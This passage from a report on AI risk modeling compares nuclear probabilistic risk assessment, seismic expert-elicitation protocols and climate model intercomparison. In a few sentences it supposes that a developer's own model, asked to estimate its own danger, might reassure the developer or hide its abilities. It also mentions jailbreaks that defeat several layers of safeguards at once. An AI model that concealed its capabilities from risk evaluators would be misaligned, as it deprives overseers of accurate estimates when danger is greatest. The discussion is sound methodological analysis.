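Larger differences appear between countries. Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, compared 11 Japanese reactors with American ones of the same generation and broadly similar design. They counted only accidents that begin inside the plant while it is running at power, and removed internal flooding from the American figures where they could. Their summary says the average Japanese core damage frequency was about a tenth of the American one, but the individual figures they list put it at about a seventh.

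Some equipment significantly affects these estimates. In certain accidents, the tank that supplies emergency cooling water runs low, and the plant must start recirculating water that has collected on the floor of the building. Automating this step removes the chance of operator error. Extra relief valves make a backup cooling method more reliable. The table lists six of the plants.

| Plant | Switch to recirculated water | Relief valves | Core damage per million reactor-years |
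|---|---|---|---|
| Takahama 3, Japan | Automatic | 3 | 0.75 |
| Ohi 3, Japan | Automatic | 2 | 1.2 |
| Mihama 3, Japan | Manual | 2 | 3.2 |
| Genkai 3, Japan | Manual | 2 | 4.3 |
| South Texas 1 and 2, US | Automatic | 2 | 3.9 |
| Indian Point 2, US | Manual | 2 | 13.2 |

The first three plants belong to one company, Kansai Electric. Its estimates are lower where the equipment is better, as they should be if the method can distinguish between designs. But Ohi 3 and South Texas match on both features, and the American estimate is about three times higher. The same is true of Genkai 3 and Indian Point 2. All four are four-loop plants, with four cooling circuits, but they differ in other ways, so this is only a rough check. There are also exceptions, such as the American plant Comanche Peak, whose estimate of 1.2 is the same as Ohi 3's.

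Narukawa and colleagues found several partial explanations for the low Japanese figures. Japanese analysts use lower failure rates for some important equipment, such as pumps and diesel generators, in a few cases about ten times lower. Safety facilities that owners added after the Fukushima accident of 2011 may halve the frequency. Loss of electrical power contributes a lot at many American plants, but the figures for those plants are often higher even without it. No single factor explained the whole difference, and Narukawa and colleagues could not separate the effects using the published data. They concluded that the low Japanese figures reflect data and modeling choices as well as equipment, and are not direct measures of safety.

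The Japanese estimates also lie close together, with the highest about six times the lowest, compared with about 46 times among the American plants. This agreement does not show that the method is better. Most of the Japanese estimates are higher than those the same industry reported in 2004, even though owners have added safety equipment since then, so the earlier figures were probably too low, and close agreement did not reveal the error.

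This comparison shows that two countries can each have written standards and still produce risk estimates that a reader cannot safely compare. It cannot measure how much the American standard achieved, because Japanese analysts follow their own country's standards and some of the American figures come from license applications that owners filed in 2001 and 2002, before Regulatory Guide 1.200 existed.

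### The NRC's own models

The NRC has its own risk models of American plants, so it does not rely entirely on owners' calculations. It has been developing these standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) models with Idaho National Laboratory since 1993, according to an NRC report on the data behind them. NRC staff use the models to review license changes and to judge how serious a safety problem is.

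The SPAR models are more uniform than the owners' PRAs. The first complete set had 72 models covering all 103 units then in operation. According to the NRC, the models share a standard approach to event trees and standard data for initiating events, equipment and human performance, which analysts can adjust for a particular plant. A difference between two SPAR results is therefore less likely to come from the analysts' habits. However, the SPAR fault trees are less detailed than the owners', and a simplification can hide a real difference between plants.

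In *Atomic Speedometers*, Lochbaum (2015) compared the NRC's risk estimates for serious safety violations since 2000 with those of the plant owners. David Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record. In all 12 comparisons, the NRC estimated a larger increase in risk than the owner did. The NRC's estimates were at least 2 times larger, with a median of about 10 times and a maximum of nearly 800 times, for flood protection at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. Lochbaum concluded that neither set of models was fit for regulatory decisions until their results came closer together.

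The typical disagreement is probably smaller than this. Lochbaum included only violations the NRC had placed in its two most serious classes, and the NRC assigns the class according to risk. If the NRC's model had given a low figure, the violation would usually not have been in the sample. An owner facing a penalty also has a reason to argue for a low figure. And these are estimates of how much a violation added to risk, which can differ widely even when two models agree on a plant's normal risk. Still, a factor of ten matters a great deal when the NRC's goal is a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year. Three of the four largest gaps involved flooding, on which analysts have much less data than on pumps.

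A study of support systems shows more clearly where such disagreements come from. Many reactors need a supply of cooling water for their pumps and other equipment. Losing it can shut down the reactor and disable the equipment that should then protect it. *SPAR Model Structural Efficiencies* (Schroeder, Henry and Ma, 2013) notes that NRC records contained no complete loss of the main service water system. These records can only put an upper limit on the frequency of such a loss, so analysts have to calculate it by combining the failure rates of components. The NRC, Idaho National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the industry, agreed on how to construct the fault trees for this calculation.

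But the SPAR estimates were still typically higher than the industry's. The main contributors were common-cause failures, in which one defect or condition disables several supposedly independent components. The working group had not agreed on how to estimate the rates of these failures. If a component fails 1 time in 100 and a tenth of those failures also disable its backup, both fail about 1 time in 1,000, ten times as often as if they were independent. Analysts using the same fault tree could therefore still disagree widely if they estimated that fraction differently. Schroeder and colleagues also found that some SPAR models did not yet use the standard method.

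The NRC's second opinion is not fully independent, either. Its staff compare the SPAR models with owners' PRAs to make sure they match the plants as built. In *PRA Counterpart Meeting* (Zoulis, 2021), an NRC branch chief asked owners to volunteer information for updating the models. This makes the SPAR models more realistic, but it also means the two models may agree partly because the NRC took something from the owner's PRA.

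### Standards for reactors with little history

Nearly all of this experience comes from light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Companies now want to license reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt. These reactors have little operating history, so they are the closest nuclear parallel to frontier AI.

The two engineering societies issued a standard for these reactors in February 2021. The NRC endorsed it, with exceptions, a year later in *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022), also known as trial Regulatory Guide 1.247. The standard is largely modeled on the one for light-water reactors, and the industry could reuse most of its peer review guidance because the review process barely depends on the technology.

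The scope had to change more, because core damage is a poor common measure for designs that include some with fuel that is already molten. The newer PRAs have to cover every source of radioactive material and follow accidents through to their effects on people. The NRC also dropped the "base PRA", a complete model of an existing plant that the owner adapts for each application. A base PRA made little sense for designs that were still changing.

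The trial has been slow. It began in May 2022 and was supposed to last two years. In early 2024 the NRC extended it, partly to gain experience with actual peer reviews, according to the NRC's *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard*. On August 20, 2026, the NRC issued a first revision of the guide with minimal changes (*Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*, 2026). The staff think the best way to resolve the remaining technical issues is to keep testing the guide on real applications. Public comments closed in October 2026, and a three-year trial follows. The NRC must then draft a final guide and invite more comments, so it is unlikely to finish it before 2030.

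Even the standard for ordinary reactors changes slowly. The societies published a substantially revised edition in 2022 and a lightly corrected one in 2024. Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.200, which endorses the 2009 edition, was still the latest on the NRC's list in August 2025. NRC staff had prepared a preliminary fourth revision by February 2022 (*Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395*, 2022), but mainly to fit planned changes in licensing rules. Those rules are changing again. In July 2026, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2026) discussed part of a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, under which requirements would vary with the risk of the reactor type. In August 2026, the NRC (2026) asked for comments on a draft guide to comprehensive risk measures for commercial plants.

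### What AI developers lack

Reactor analysts have three advantages that AI developers do not.

The first is a bounded set of failures. A reactor causes a catastrophe mainly by releasing radioactive material, most of which is in the core, so analysts can start from core damage and work backward. The NRC also gives them a list of hazards to consider. AI models could contribute to harm in many unrelated ways, often through people who change their plans when a safeguard stops them. Nuclear standards are least helpful for this kind of deliberate misuse, which is central to most AI risk models. The only hazards that the joint standard explicitly excludes are deliberate attacks, such as sabotage and terrorism, so AI developers cannot borrow methods for analyzing misuse from the nuclear industry.

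Reactor analysts also have decades of failure records from thousands of similar pumps, valves and generators in American plants. They can estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened by using the failure rates of parts that fail fairly often. AI developers can do some of this, for example by running thousands of tests to see how often a filter misses a dangerous request. Unlike pumps, however, filters face attackers who look for weaknesses, and an attacker who gets past a filter once may repeat the method and share it. Common-cause failures are also likely to be a serious problem, because one jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards) may defeat several layers at once.

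Finally, an owner may run the same nuclear plant for decades, so a PRA that takes years to build, review and correct is still useful when it is finished. AI developers release new models every few months and change safeguards in between, so a developer might replace a model before a review team has closed its findings on it.

Nuclear practice offers a partial answer to this last problem. Plant owners distinguish between maintaining a PRA, such as by adding new failure data, and upgrading it, such as by adopting a new method. Only an upgrade needs another peer review. Outside reviewers could likewise check an AI developer's risk model once, and the developer could then update it with new test results for each release. This would work only while new AI models resembled the old ones. If a new AI model had a capability that created a new pathway to harm, the developer would need to restructure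 the risk model and have it reviewed again, and the reviewers would have no operating history with which to check the new part.

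## Protocols for eliciting expert judgment

AI developers don't have long failure records, so many of the numbers in their risk models have to come from experts. Nuclear analysts have the same problem with earthquakes in the eastern United States, where large ones are very rare. In the 1980s, two research groups asked experts about these earthquakes and got very different results for the same power plants. The disagreement led to a protocol for expert elicitation, which means questioning experts in a structured way to obtain probabilities and then combining their answers.

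### Two studies of the same plants

A seismic hazard analysis estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. Analysts need to know how often earthquakes of each size occur nearby and how strongly each would shake the site. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated this hazard for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at all 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) separately covered 56 of them for the industry. According to Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, Livermore questioned 11 experts on earthquakes and 5 on ground motion, while EPRI put its earthquake questions to six teams. Some experts took part in both studies.

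A panel of the National Research Council found that the two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order. But Livermore's mean estimates were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Each study's errors were shared across sites, so they mostly canceled when the sites were compared but remained in the estimate for any one plant.

The medians were much closer than the means, because the two studies differed most in how uncertain they were. In DOE's *Some Observed Differences and Consistencies* (1992), the US Department of Energy compared the 85th percentile of each study's estimates with the median. For moderate shaking, the ratio was about 3 to 4.5 for EPRI and 7 to 9 for Livermore. If estimates follow a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal) with standard deviation σ in natural logarithms, then:

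85th percentile ÷ median = e^(1.036σ)

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

The mean is 2.3 times the median at a ratio of 3.75, the middle of EPRI's range, and 7.5 times the median at a ratio of 8, the middle of Livermore's. So even with identical medians, Livermore's mean would have been about three times EPRI's. This comparison is rough because EPRI's estimates were not close to lognormal.

Livermore first investigated in 1987 and attributed the differences between its results and EPRI's to technical choices. For example, Livermore had corrected for local soil conditions and EPRI had not. These choices explained how the results differed, but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. Livermore researchers later traced much of the problem to the questions the experts had been asked.

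Seismologists usually describe a region's earthquakes with the line log N = a − bm, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m. In its questionnaires, Livermore asked experts for a and b, with an uncertainty range for each. Suppose an expert's best guesses are a = 3 and b = 1 (invented numbers). These values give one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every 10 years, and one of magnitude 7 or more every 10,000 years. The expert is sure of the first rate, because instruments record small earthquakes, but thinks b could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. To keep the rate at magnitude 4 fixed, a must be 2.2 when b is 0.8, and 3.8 when b is 1.2. The highest rate the expert considers possible at magnitude 7 comes from b = 0.8, and is one every 2,500 years or so.

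But the questionnaire records only separate ranges for a and b. An analyst who treats them as independent will sometimes combine a = 3.8 with b = 0.8. That pair gives a magnitude 7 earthquake every 63 years, but also four magnitude 4 earthquakes a year, which is 40 times the recorded rate.

In 1992 Livermore's analysts interviewed the experts individually and asked for the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes instead. They also showed the experts the curves their old answers implied. Sobel reports that the experts' preferred values changed little but their uncertainty fell substantially. The new answers and updated ground-motion models together cut the estimated mean frequency of shaking above 0.2g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity) by a factor of 5 to 30. The new answers alone accounted for a factor of about 5.

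The National Research Council panel considered the remaining gap small enough to count as satisfactory agreement. But some of the improvement came from better ground-motion models rather than better questions, and nobody had an independent measurement to confirm the new level.

### The SSHAC process

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to develop a method that different organizations could apply independently and get comparable results. The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), did not fully explain the gap between the two studies, but it concluded that differences between such studies came mainly from procedure, including how analysts questioned experts and combined their answers.

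SSHAC separated three roles that earlier studies had blurred. A proponent argues for a particular model, often their own. An evaluator weighs all the credible models and data impartially. An integrator turns the evaluation into a probability distribution. One scientist can play different roles at different times, but an expert who argues for a favorite model while acting as an evaluator will distort the result.

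The committee also defined four levels of study, which differ in how much the wider field takes part.

| Level | Who makes the assessment | How other experts take part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small technical team | Mainly through their published work |
| 2 | A small technical team | The team also contacts them with questions |
| 3 | A larger technical team | They present and debate their models at workshops |
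| 4 | A panel of experts, with a facilitator who combines their assessments | They present and debate their models at workshops |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) treat Levels 3 and 4 as giving a regulator about equal confidence. Cost rises most between Levels 2 and 3. American plant owners used Level 3 when they reassessed their earthquake hazards after the Fukushima accident.

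A Level 3 study has three workshops. At the first, the team identifies the questions that matter most and the available data. At the second, proponents defend competing models. The team then builds a preliminary model. At the third workshop, it sees how its choices affect the calculated hazard and answers the reviewers' challenges. The reviewers are independent of the team and follow the work from the start, so they can object before the team has committed itself. SSHAC calls this participatory peer review. The study is complete only when the reviewers have sent the sponsor a closing letter.

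The team aims to capture the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. The guidelines acknowledge that no quantitative test can show whether the team has succeeded. A regulator has to rely on the reviewers' judgment that the team considered the right evidence and followed the process.

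In their 1997 report, Budnitz and colleagues wanted the result to represent what the whole scientific community would believe if everyone had studied the evidence. They therefore proposed asking panelists first for their own views and then for their estimate of the community's view. The second answer offered a way to handle outliers. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, could occur throughout the northwestern United States. On an equally weighted panel of five, that opinion would get a fifth of the weight. If the expert agreed that only one seismologist in a hundred would share it, a facilitator could reduce its weight to a hundredth.

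SSHAC's workshops gave some support to this approach. Experts varied in which single ground-motion model they would use, but their answers were remarkably similar when the organizers asked them to assign weights across all the models. AI experts who disagree about which pathway to catastrophe is most plausible might likewise agree on how to distribute probability across the pathways. But the relevant expert community is harder to define in AI, where a panel of developers' employees might give a very different picture of expert opinion from a panel of their critics.

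Using a shared process does not guarantee a stable estimate. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, when analysts tested the SSHAC guidance at two nuclear plants, their seismic hazard estimate was higher than Livermore's revised estimate for Watts Bar and slightly lower for Vogtle. A follow-up study traced the increase at Watts Bar to different earthquake zones around the site and a modified ground-motion model.

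### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

SSHAC studies are expensive. Other fields use lighter protocols, which differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and whether their answers count equally.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions and collects the answers privately. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, often with the reasons given for the most extreme answers, and the experts revise their answers. This continues for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle, and the group's answer is usually the final median. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But experts may move toward the median simply because it is the median, so convergence is weak evidence of accuracy.

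The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the question and answers privately. For a quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes.
2. The facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers and leads a discussion, mainly to share evidence and find out whether people read the question differently. Nobody has to agree.
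3. Each expert gives a second private answer.
4. The analyst rescales the ranges to the same level of confidence and averages them, usually with equal weights.

The mathematician Roger Cooke's method weights experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the analyst knows. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the questions of interest and for the test questions, of which there are often ten or more. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5 percent of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 percent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 percent above the 95th. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls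 below a cutoff get no weight.

Overconfidence lowers an expert's calibration score sharply. If, on 20 test questions, four true answers fall below the expert's range, four fall above it, and six fall in each of the two middle intervals, the score is about 0.006. An expert who matches the expected proportions exactly scores 1.

*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) provides the best evidence on whether performance weights help. It covers 33 studies. When the same test questions were used to set the weights and judge the result, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 studies. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80 percent of the test questions and judged them on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26, on a score that combines calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. Performance weights gave ranges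 that were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, but their calibration was only about 75 percent as good.

Performance weighting probably helps on ordinary questions, although one of the two researchers invented the method. It is less attractive for questions about catastrophes, where giving too narrow a range could be the worst mistake. Good test questions are also scarce. An analyst could ask AI experts to predict unpublished evaluation results or next year's count of ransomware attacks, but someone who predicts these well may know little about engineered pathogens. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated expert estimates as one obstacle to AI risk modeling.

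Budnitz and colleagues consider equal weights appropriate only if the experts are equally credible and depend on one another's data and models to the same degree. They hoped to create these conditions by showing all the experts the same evidence and making them discuss it.

### How the combination rule changes the result

In the earlier example of attacks on water utilities, criminals made 50 attempts a year and each success cost $30 million. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. Four say 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 percent. The table shows the expected annual harm if the fifth says 10 percent and if the fifth says 40 percent.

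| How the analyst combines the answers | Fifth expert says 10% | Fifth expert says 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $40.8 million | $130.8 million |
| Geometric mean | $15 million | $19.8 million |
| Median | $15 million | $15 million |
| Fifth expert has a weight of 1/100, the others share the rest | $14.9 million | $19.4 million |

From the same experts' answers, one developer could report $130.8 million and another $19.8 million, depending on the rule each uses to combine them. The arithmetic mean suits someone who cares about average harm and thinks each expert has a one-in-five chance of being right. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are estimating the same thing and tend to be wrong by a multiplicative factor. The arithmetic mean lets the fifth expert's answer determine the result even if that expert misread the question, while the other three rules nearly ignore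 it even if the expert knows about a real weakness in the utilities' defenses.

### Human experts in AI risk studies

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has made one of the first attempts to use an expert elicitation protocol for quantitative AI risk models. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which follows the IDEA protocol, experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each quantity.

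*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattacks, but a human panel worked on only one of them. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a facilitated discussion of their disagreements in between. They estimated how an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage.

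The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while two estimates of the number of attackers can easily differ a hundredfold. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so their estimates varied most for the most capable AI models. Their confidence in judging their own uncertainty also varied widely. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

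To combine the answers, they simulated the total harm many times from each expert's estimates and pooled the results. If every expert counts equally, the pooled mean is the arithmetic mean of the experts' individual means, so a single very high estimate of the number of attackers or the damage could dominate it, as high estimates did in the Livermore study.

### Language models as simulated experts

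Few people know both AI and a particular threat well, and asking them about every number in nine risk models would take a long time. Murray and colleagues therefore also asked language models to give estimates in the personas of various experts. One human expert checked the resulting estimates of AI's effect for implausible values.

For the scenario that the human panel had assessed, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to the panel's, but their estimates of quantities and of total risk were lower, often much lower for quantities. The gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the humans, especially for highly capable AI.

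Agreement with humans may show only that a language model can reproduce what experts tend to say, which it could have learned from their writing. When the model and the experts disagreed, it is unclear which was wrong. The narrow ranges are more worrying, because human experts already tend to be overconfident. These results come from one scenario and models available in 2025, and newer models may do better.

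Using AI to estimate the risk of AI is also circular. A language model learns mostly from text written before the newest systems existed, so it may underestimate how much they help attackers. That would fit the pattern Murray and colleagues found, though it is not the only explanation. A developer might also ask its own model how dangerous that model is. If the model tended to reassure its developer or hide its abilities, the estimate would be too low when the danger was greatest. Using another company's model would avoid this conflict of interest, but the two models might still share errors. Ten personas of one model are more like one expert answering ten times than ten independent experts, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

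Simulated experts could still be useful for first drafts and for finding the few numbers that most affect the result. A human panel could then concentrate on those numbers.

### What developers could share

Developers could adopt the same procedure without agreeing on the answers. They could use the same question wording, the same percentiles, two rounds with a discussion, and the same rule for combining answers. They could also publish each expert's anonymous answers and reasons, so that readers who prefer another rule can recalculate the total. Livermore's experience suggests asking experts about quantities they can check against observations, such as the number of attacks in a year, instead of abstract parameters.

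Another useful practice from SSHAC studies is to hide the absolute level of early results from experts. The guidelines suggest that analysts show experts how much each assumption changes the hazard but not whether the total is near a design limit, because experts might otherwise adjust their answers to stay below it. Experts working for an AI developer could likewise estimate risks without knowing what total would trigger new safeguards. SSHAC sponsors may attend the workshops only as observers, and AI developers could accept the same restriction.

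A single panel of experts could estimate the number of attackers and the damage per attack once for all developers, then examine each developer's test results to judge how much its AI model would help attackers. If the panel tended to guess high or low, the error would largely cancel when comparing developers. Developers could not pick sympathetic experts, and the few people with the right knowledge would not have to answer the same questions for every company. But developers would have to show confidential results to outsiders, and whoever chose the panel would strongly influence every estimate.

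The greatest loss from harmonization would be the second opinion. The gap between Livermore's results and EPRI's prompted years of investigation. If the NRC had commissioned only the Livermore study, that study would still have ranked the sites sensibly, and the flawed questions might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The nuclear industry has since given up some of this protection. The EPRI Journal describes EPRI, the Department of Energy and the NRC working together on a single seismic project for the central and eastern United States.

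AI developers could divide the experts at random into two panels that follow the same protocol without contact. The difference between their results would show how much the estimate depends on who answers. It would not reveal a fault in the questions, because both panels would answer the same ones, so a regulator should occasionally pay a separate group to write its own questions.

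## Common scenarios and model intercomparison in climate science

Climate scientists have built dozens of separate climate models. For more than three decades, they have compared them by running every model on the same inputs, which is called model intercomparison. The modeling groups agree on the inputs and the output format, but each group decides how its own model works. This preserves the separate estimates that a single method would eliminate, and the groups can often find out why those estimates differ.

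### One experiment for every model

The first large exercise of this kind, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), began around 1990. An atmospheric model needs sea surface temperatures as input, and in AMIP every group used the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice. If a model then produced too little rain over India, the error had to come from how it simulated the atmosphere or land surface, since the ocean conditions were observed.

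In 1995 the World Climate Research Programme set up the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) for coupled models, which simulate the ocean as well as the atmosphere. CMIP is now in its seventh phase. In *Guest post*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expect more than 30 modeling centers to contribute over five million gigabytes of data.

A small panel of climate scientists coordinates the project. Its members described the sixth phase, CMIP6, in a paper by Eyring, Bony and colleagues (2016), *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design*. The panel sets a few experiments for everyone and leaves the rest to sub-projects, each with its own question, such as how clouds respond to warming. Researchers proposed nearly 30 sub-projects for CMIP6 and the panel endorsed 21. A sub-project needed about eight modeling centers willing to run its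 most important experiments. Its organizers also had to adopt the common data standards and explain in advance how they would analyze the results. Modeling centers choose which sub-projects to join, but they all have to run these five simulations:

| Experiment | What the group does | Minimum length | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP | Runs the atmosphere over observed sea temperatures and ice | 36 years | Finding errors that don't come from the ocean |
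| Control | Holds conditions at their 1850 levels | 500 years | Measuring natural variability |
| Abrupt quadrupling | Multiplies carbon dioxide by four overnight, then holds it there | 150 years | Measuring how strongly the model responds |
| Gradual increase | Raises carbon dioxide by 1 percent a year | 150 years | Measuring how fast the model responds |
| Historical | Follows the record of gases, volcanoes, sunlight and land use from 1850 to 2014 | 165 years | Checking the model against observations |

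The panel kept this list short because centers had complained about the workload and some felt that CMIP's schedule was distorting their model development. Most groups run these experiments anyway when they build a new version. A group that makes a change that could affect the results, such as using a finer grid, should run them again.

Groups also use the same historical data in the required runs. Eyring and colleagues accept that separate data sets might better represent the uncertainty about, say, past air pollution, but then nobody could distinguish that uncertainty from differences in how the models respond. They therefore vary the inputs only in a separate sub-project. This answers part of the worry that common assumptions hide uncertainty, since analysts can fix a number in one set of runs and vary it in another.

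Each group then writes its results in the same file structure, describes its model using an agreed vocabulary, and puts everything in a shared public archive, so a researcher can write one program to analyze the results from every model.

### Tracing a difference to its cause

Nobody expects carbon dioxide to quadruple overnight, but a large and simple change shows clearly how a model behaves. After the change, the simulated planet absorbs more energy than it gives off. This surplus, N, shrinks as the planet warms by T degrees:

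N = F − λT

F is the initial surplus, in watts per square meter, and λ is the extra energy the planet loses for each degree of warming. Analysts estimate both by plotting N against T over the 150 years and fitting a line. Warming stops when N reaches zero, so the final warming is F/λ. Quadrupling carbon dioxide is two doublings, which each add roughly the same warming, so half of F/λ is the model's climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide.

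Analysts can also split λ into the contributions of different processes. The table does this for two invented models with an F of 8.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra heat that a warmer planet radiates | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Water vapor and the temperature profile of the air | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Loss of reflective snow and ice | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Clouds | −0.35 | −0.8 |
| λ (the sum) | 1.25 | 0.8 |
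| Climate sensitivity | 3.2°C | 5.0°C |

Clouds account for the whole difference between these models, so researchers would know to study clouds. Researchers have found similar results in real comparisons. In 1989 Robert Cess and colleagues compared 14 atmospheric models whose sensitivity varied about threefold, and traced most of the variation to clouds. In 2020 Mark Zelinka and colleagues found sensitivities between 1.8°C and 5.6°C in 27 CMIP6 models. The average was higher than in the previous phase, mainly because low clouds outside the tropics shrank and reflected less sunlight as the simulated climate warmed, but the increase was not statistically significant.

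Even with common inputs, not every difference between models could be traced to its cause. Two models given the same carbon dioxide can have different values of F because they calculate radiation differently. According to Eyring and colleagues, nobody had measured this difference carefully in earlier phases, which made it hard to tell why one model warmed more than another. For CMIP6, the panel urged every group to run extra simulations to measure it.

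### From a storyline to a range of warming

For projections of the future, groups also need common assumptions about emissions. A sub-project called ScenarioMIP provides them. One of its scenarios for CMIP6 was SSP2-4.5. As CGIAR's *What's next* explains, "SSP2" refers to a "middle of the road" storyline about society, and "4.5" is the extra energy in 2100, in watts per square meter, that the planet would absorb because of human activity. Researchers turned this definition into a projection of warming in several steps:

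1. Teams that model the economy, energy and land use worked out emissions that fit the storyline and the target. ScenarioMIP used one team's version as the "marker".
2. Analysts adjusted the emissions so that they joined up with the historical record.
3. A simple model of the carbon cycle converted emissions into concentrations. Carbon dioxide reached about 600 parts per million in 2100, more than twice the preindustrial level.
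4. Climate modeling groups ran their models on these concentrations and published the output.
5. The authors of the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, combined the output with observed warming and other evidence on climate sensitivity.

The IPCC's best estimate for SSP2-4.5 was 2.7°C of warming by 2081–2100 compared with 1850–1900, with a very likely range of 2.1°C to 3.5°C.

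This range leaves out some uncertainty because the climate models all used one team's emissions and the same concentrations, although scientists don't know exactly how much carbon dioxide forests and oceans will absorb as the planet warms. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) now ask groups whose models include a carbon cycle to calculate concentrations from emissions instead, which will probably widen the range of results. The same groups should also run at least one scenario with fixed concentrations, so that analysts can see how much of the spread comes from the carbon cycle.

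So the point at which a common method fixes the inputs determines which uncertainties appear in the results.

### Why thirty models are not thirty opinions

CMIP's models are the ones that groups chose to build and submit, so the share of models that produce a result can't be read as the probability of that result. Suppose 5 of 30 models warm by more than 4°C. If another center submitted a slightly modified copy of one of those five, the share would rise to 6 of 31, even though nobody had learned anything about the climate.

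Such copying is common because climate models contain so much code that few centers write all of it themselves. In *Climate model genealogy* (2011), David Masson and Reto Knutti grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. Models from the same institution usually ended up close together, as did successive versions of one model and models from different institutions that used versions of the same atmospheric code. Masson and Knutti concluded that analysts could not justify treating the models as independent.

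In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011), Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler studied the errors that 24 models made in simulating the climate of the 20th century. Because the errors were correlated, the 24 models contained only about as much information as 7.5 to 9 independent ones, depending on the method of calculation. Shared code and shared institutions explained only part of the correlation. Even models with no obvious connection made similar errors, perhaps because their builders rely on the same scientific literature and face the same limits on computing power.

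Modelers who are free to choose their own methods can therefore still make many of the same choices. Intercomparison preserves the existing independence among models without adding to it.

### Models that ran too hot

For years, assessors usually weighted every model equally. CMIP6 made this hard to defend. Ten of the 27 models in Zelinka's comparison had a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C, but the IPCC, which also drew on evidence from past climates and observed warming, judged that the true value was likely between 2.5°C and 4°C. It therefore did not base its main projections on a simple average of the models.

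Many other researchers continued to use the average. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2022) warned in *Nature* that studies of climate impacts were overstating future warming as a result. They suggested leaving out models whose transient response was outside the IPCC's likely range of 1.4°C to 2.2°C. The transient response is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled in the gradual experiment, after about 70 years. Alternatively, researchers could study the effects of a set amount of warming, such as 2°C, whenever each model reached it. A hot model would then still be useful, because its rainfall patterns at 2°C may be realistic even if it gets there too early.

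Other researchers give each model a weight instead of excluding some altogether. Knutti and colleagues proposed this formula in 2017:

weight of model i ∝ exp(−D_i²/σ_D²) ÷ [1 + Σ exp(−S_ij²/σ_S²)]

D_i is the distance between model i and observations, and S_ij is the distance between models i and j. The sum covers every model j other than i. The analyst chooses σ_D, which determines how poorly a model must fit observations before its weight is much affected, and σ_S, which determines how closely it must resemble another model to have such an effect.

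Suppose four models fit the observations equally well. Two are nearly identical and project 5°C of warming, while two unrelated models project 3°C and 2.5°C. The simple average is 3.9°C. Under the formula, the near-identical pair counts as one model, and the average falls to 3.5°C. If the pair instead fit the observations poorly enough that its combined weight was multiplied by 0.37, the average would fall to 3.1°C.

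This approach needs many observations. Climate scientists have a long temperature record, though they can still disagree about which observations matter most. Analysts of AI catastrophes could measure how similar their risk models are, but they have almost no observations for measuring D.

### A scenario mistaken for a forecast

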